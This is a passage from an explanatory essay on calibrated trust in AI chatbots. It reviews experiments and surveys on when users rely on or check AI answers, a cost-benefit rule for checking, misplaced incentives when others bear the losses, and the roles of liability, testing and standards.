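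The balance gets worse as models improve. If the chatbot is right 99% of the time, 99 of every 100 interruptions are for right answers. The remaining error could still be serious, but a developer who looks at ratings or return visits will mostly see users' annoyance.

Ratings can also favour features that make reliance worse. A developer who judged clarifying questions by user satisfaction would probably keep them, without learning that people had accepted more flawed recommendations. If links raise trust whether or not they work, a developer gains much more by adding them than by making sure they support the answer. In Li and Aral's experiment, people also trusted answers less when a notice said that only a small percentage of other users had found them helpful. The percentages were random, so such notices can influence trust even when they have no connection to reliability.

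Honest confidence labels carry a commercial risk. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether answers had been right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. One interviewee said that after a wrong answer with high confidence he would be "very mad" and probably wouldn't use AI again. A developer might respond by making the labels more cautious, which could help users if the model had been overconfident, or might decide that showing no label is safer.

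Developers could interrupt users only when an answer is doubtful and a mistake would be serious. If ten of the 100 answers in the example contained four of the five errors, the developer could limit the extra step to those ten. Users would then face ten interruptions instead of 100, and four of them would be for answers that were actually wrong. This requires a model whose confidence is a fairly good guide to its errors, and users would still get no warning about some errors.

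Some remedies are also popular. People in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues rated answers with sources more highly, and many chatbots now provide them. Customers who face the consequences of errors may even ask for remedies that slow them down. Lawyers can be sanctioned for citing invented cases, as they were in Mata v. Avianca, so a law firm has good reason to want software that prevents anyone from filing a citation before opening the judgment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval land dispute has much less reason to accept such a delay.

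## Is calibrated trust the right goal?

Much of the research on trust in AI aims at calibrated trust, and Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, call this the dominant way of framing decisions that people make with AI's help. The usual argument for it has four premises:

1. People get good results from AI only if their reliance on it matches its reliability.
2. How far people rely on a system depends on how far they trust it.
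3. Users can learn how reliable a system is.
4. Changing users' trust is the best way to change their reliance.

If all four are true, designers should aim for calibrated trust. Each is partly true, but all of them have important exceptions.

### When calibrated trust doesn't improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether calibrated trust leads to better decisions. In the study, 72 online workers used census facts, such as age and occupation, to predict whether each of 40 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use an AI's instead. They gained 5 cents if their final answer was right and lost 2 cents if it was wrong. Half of them also saw how confident the AI was in each case.

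The confidence scores did calibrate trust. People who saw them followed the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level of confidence. But the scores did not significantly improve final accuracy. People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the AI 75%. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, who did worse than the AI even where it was least confident. Knowing that the AI was unsure didn't help them much because they had no better answer of their own.

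The table shows why this matters by adding a second user to the earlier example of accurate confidence scores. Both users get 70% of questions right without the AI, and both know exactly how reliable it is on each half of the questions.

| | AI | User equally good at all questions | User who finds the same questions hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions where the AI is confident | 95% | 70% | 90% |
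| Questions where the AI is unsure | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| All questions, working alone | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| All questions, following whoever is more likely to be right | | 82.5% | 75% |

Both users have perfectly calibrated trust, but only the first can do better than the AI. The second would do just as well by accepting all of the AI's output.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust would help more if people knew things that the AI didn't. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't confirm it. Telling some participants the person's marital status, which the AI didn't know, made no significant difference. The AI was almost as accurate without that fact, so knowing it may not have given participants much of an advantage. Only 36 participants saw confidence scores, so the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement.

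Even an accurate confidence score can mislead users if it ignores what they know. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, and 70 are right. The user has good reason to doubt 50 of the answers, and only 25 of those are right. The user has no idea whether the other 50 are right, and 45 of them are. The 70% score is correct on average but too high for the first group and too low for the second.

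*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that in some situations a rational person can never make the best decisions using scores that are merely calibrated. They can if the scores also fit their confidence in their own judgement in a particular way. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this idea with a game in which people guessed the colour of a card from a partly hidden pile, and concluded that the fit affects how useful the AI's help is. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), a perfect fit also makes it possible to learn more efficiently how best to use the AI.

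These results show that calibrated trust is not enough, but they don't show that it is useless. Users also need to compare the AI with whatever they would do without it, like the student and the librarian looking for citations. Guo and colleagues point out that if neither the user nor the AI is better than guessing, it hardly matters how often the user follows the AI. Miscalibrated trust is therefore not necessarily harmful.

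### Relying on a system without much trust

People often rely on AI that they don't fully trust. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 63% used generative AI at least rarely, but only 11% of respondents found its results very trustworthy. Still, more people called the results trustworthy than untrustworthy. Users and non-users were about equally likely to think generative AI often makes mistakes, so expecting mistakes was apparently not what kept people from using it.

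The benefits of generative AI can outweigh its errors, as they did for the daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues studied. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, users' desire to avoid risks or find out what a system can do may also influence reliance.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a trade-off between effort and reward. The researchers had people find a maze's correct exit with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. To keep trust from affecting the results, they didn't give the AI a human name or manner, state its accuracy, or tell people during the main task whether their answers were right.

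In one experiment, 114 people solved mazes with an AI's help, for a bonus of 1 cent each on some mazes and 50 cents each on others. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was larger. The same people were using the same AI, so a change in trust is an unlikely explanation. They probably thought checking was more worthwhile.

The effort of checking the AI's answers also mattered. In the largest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI highlighted its proposed route. Highlighting made no clear difference in smaller mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than an answer with no explanation, probably because following them through the maze took a lot of work. In a group of 15 people, the route turned blue wherever it passed through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.

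A maze is unusual because anyone with enough patience can check the route. Someone who asks an AI whether a lump is harmless can't check the answer by trying harder, however much is at stake. Trust also affects whether people check, since those who think an error is unlikely have less reason to look for one. Reliance therefore depends on trust, the effort of checking and the importance of the answer.

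### When checking is worth the effort

Users can learn how reliable a system is only if they get feedback, and they often have to work for it by checking answers themselves. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four things:

- *p*, the chance that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the chance that a check finds the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss from an error that nobody finds
- *c*, the cost of a check

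A user who doesn't check loses *p* × *L* on average. A user who does check pays *c* and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* from errors that the check misses. Checking is therefore better when *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to:

***p* × *d* × *L* > *c***

The simpler rule used earlier assumed that a check always finds the error, so that *d* is 1.

For example, an office worker asks a chatbot for figures to put in a report. The chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, and a two-minute check catches 80% of errors. An error would mean 100 minutes of extra work for her in an important report and 10 minutes in a rough draft.

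| | Time a check saves on average | Time it takes | Should she check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important report | 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Rough draft | 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| Important report, but she thinks the chatbot is wrong only 1% of the time | She expects 0.8 minutes, but it is really 4 | 2 minutes | Yes, but she won't |

Her excessive trust in the last case wastes time. Over 100 such answers, she would lose an average of 500 minutes by never checking, compared with 300 if she checked them all. But for the rough draft, accepting answers uncritically is reasonable because checking them all would take up more of her time than the errors do.

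Under this rule, poor calibration does harm only when it puts the user's estimate of the chance of error on the wrong side of the threshold for checking. For the important report, checking is worthwhile if that chance is above 2.5%, so she makes the right decision whether she thinks it is 5% or 50%. For the rough draft, the threshold is 25%. Someone who thinks the chatbot is wrong 1% of the time and someone who thinks 20% are both badly calibrated, but both are right to skip the check.

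People's reasons for checking resemble this rule. Of the 890 people who gave Kelley and colleagues a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked AI results at least sometimes. Some checked because a wrong result would make them look foolish or let down a client (a large *L*). Those who rarely checked said that the task was unimportant (a small *L*), that AI was usually right (a small *p*) or that they were "using AI to be quick and that's an extra step" (a large *c*). About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which saves effort but misses plausible errors. These answers are self-reported, and people may check less than they think.

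Under this rule, a user who wrongly thinks errors are rare doesn't check, and so never discovers the mistake. Even if the office worker tested her belief with 25 checks, she would have a 36% chance of finding no errors. By her own estimate, those checks would waste about 30 minutes overall.

Still, checking one answer can also help her judge later ones. If she learns that the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, she will save an average of two minutes on every important answer from then on. Occasional checks are therefore worthwhile for someone who will ask hundreds of similar questions, but much less useful for someone making a single decision about a pension.

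Making checks quicker doesn't always help, because a quick check may find fewer errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people judged data that an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations written by a language model let them judge the data quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. If a tool cut the office worker's check from two minutes to half a minute, but the check caught only 20% of errors, she would lose an average of 4.5 minutes per important answer instead of 3. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on checking and reliance, distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from those that make it seem more authoritative, though explanations written by a language model may do both.

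### When someone else bears the loss

Even a user with perfectly calibrated trust may check too little if other people bear most of the harm from errors. Suppose a wrong figure wastes 10 minutes of an employee's time but does the employer harm equivalent to losing 100 minutes. The employee knows that the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and sensibly doesn't check, although the employer would be better off if they did. Better calibration can't solve this, because the employee already knows the error rate.

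*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) proves that access to AI can make even a rational worker with accurate beliefs about the AI less valuable to an employer. Its model also includes the work of correcting an error. If redoing the task takes time *w* and succeeds with probability *r*, checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × (*r* × *L* − *w*) exceeds *c*. In the important report, if redoing the work took 45 minutes and succeeded 90% of the time, a check would save only 1.8 minutes on average and would no longer be worth the two minutes it takes.

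Better AI can make the work worse. Consider an employee who does a task correctly 95% of the time by hand, which takes 10 minutes, and who loses 50 minutes if the result is wrong. They can't easily check an AI's work. Doing the task by hand takes an average of 12.5 minutes, including time lost to errors. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, they would lose an average of 15 minutes to errors, so they don't use it. If a new version is right 80% of the time, the average loss falls to 10 minutes and they hand the task over. The share of tasks done correctly then falls from 95% to 80%.

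Huang and colleagues apply their model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with an AI's help, but took about a third less time with the AI. A difference of two cases could easily be chance, and the researchers offer the example only to show how to use the model.

Employers could reward workers for checking. In the model, this leads more of them to check, though some might check only superficially. Calibrated trust still helps, because workers who overestimate the AI check even less, but it can't make workers care about losses that fall on someone else.

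### Choices that go beyond accepting or rejecting an answer

The rule for checking also assumes that users have a rough idea of what could go wrong and how bad it would be. Benk and Sokol call problems where this is true "small-world" problems. In "large-world" problems, people don't know all the options or consequences, and may not be able to find out.

In one example, a hiker reaches a fork in thick fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. But that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance, so trust in its answer was not the problem. The hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask someone more experienced.

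Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels of decision: choosing an option, choosing how to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. Calibrated trust helps people decide whether to leave a choice to AI, but doing so is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can also follow a rule or take small steps. For example, someone considering a move to a new city could rent a room there for a month, which limits the harm of a mistake whether or not a chatbot's advice is good.

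The hiker's trust was arguably poorly calibrated after all. If trust is relative to a contract, as Jacovi and colleagues argue, the hiker was right to trust the tool about distance but wrong to trust it about safety. But knowing the tool's limits would not have told the hiker which question to ask instead. Personal questions without a right answer raise the same problem.

Benk and Sokol accept that calibrated trust suits well-defined problems. For other problems, they propose that people and AI work out the uncertainties together, but they don't test this proposal. The approach could have its own risks, because a chatbot that helps someone decide what they want may influence them more than one that only recommends a course of action.

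### Whether AI is the right kind of thing to trust

In 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission called for "trustworthy AI". Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, objects that people can rely on AI but can't properly trust it. Like Baier, Ryan distinguishes trust from mere reliance. In Ryan's view, to trust someone is to expect them to act out of goodwill, or to expect them to do what they ought to do and hold them responsible if they don't. Ryan argues that AI fits neither description because it has no feelings and can't bear moral responsibility. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* also concludes that people can rely on medical AI but can't trust it.

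Much of this disagreement is about words. Reliance, as Ryan uses the term, includes an expectation about how a system will perform, which is close to what Lee and See call trust. A patient who uses a chatbot needs that expectation to be accurate, whichever term is used. Most of the case for calibration would therefore still hold under Ryan's preferred phrase, "reliable AI".

Ryan's concern about responsibility is more serious. If a self-driving car crashes because of its software, people who think the software broke their trust may blame it instead of the manufacturer. Making calibrated trust the goal carries a similar risk, since a company could say that an injured user had trusted its product too much. Many of the chatbot users Volpato and colleagues interviewed already thought users were mainly responsible for bad outcomes.

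Ryan would rather ask whether the organisations behind AI are trustworthy. People who buy something on eBay rely on the website to work, but they trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud. Ryan discusses only AI built for limited tasks, and today's chatbots can do far more. But a wider range of abilities doesn't by itself give a chatbot goodwill or make it responsible for what it does.

### Testing, liability and standards

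Few people who take a painkiller know how often it works, and almost none test it themselves. Regulators require trials before a company can sell it, doctors and pharmacists control access to riskier drugs, and the manufacturer may have to pay if a faulty product harms someone. Perhaps AI should be similar, with testing, liability and standards providing most of the protection that now depends on users judging when to trust it.

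A developer can fix an error once for everyone. Suppose people use a chatbot for 10 million rough drafts, each with a 5% chance of an error that wastes 10 minutes. Spending two minutes checking a draft isn't worthwhile, since the average loss is only 30 seconds, but the losses add up to 5 million minutes. If the developer can halve the error rate with 500,000 minutes of staff time, users save five times as much time as the staff spend. The developer may have little reason to do this if only users bear the losses, but liability would give it one.

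The comparison with medicines is weaker in other ways. Every tablet in a packet is meant to be the same, while a chatbot writes a new answer each time. Its developer can test a large sample of answers but can't check whether each one suits the user who receives it. Advice to take ibuprofen may be fine for most people but dangerous for someone with kidney disease who didn't mention it. Bean and colleagues also found that people using a chatbot did much worse on medical scenarios than the model did when tested alone.

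Institutions also can't know how much each answer matters. A wrong train time might delay one passenger by 20 minutes and make another lose a job. Neither passenger can decide whether to check the official timetable from the error rate alone, even if it is very low.

Medicines also require judgement from their users, who have to read the leaflet and tell the doctor what else they are taking. It may be better to ask who can most easily improve each part of the decision.

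| Part of the decision | What could improve it | Who could do this |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | Better models, testing before release | Developers, regulators |
| Chance that a check finds it | Sources that expose errors, training | Developers, employers |
| Cost of a check | The relevant passage beside each claim | Developers |
| Loss from an error | An undo button, a trial run, insurance | Developers, employers, users |
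| Who bears the loss | Liability, rewards for careful checking | Lawmakers, courts, employers |
| User's belief about the chance of an error | Feedback, accurate confidence scores, published test results | Developers, regulators, users |

Calibrated trust concerns only the last row of the table. It is worth improving, especially when a mistaken belief would lead someone to skip a check they need. But when a check would take an hour or a mistake would harm someone else, a designer or lawmaker may do more good by changing a factor in one of the other rows. A regulator can require a low error rate and a developer can link to the timetable, but the passenger still has to decide whether to check the timetable, because only she knows she has an interview at nine.
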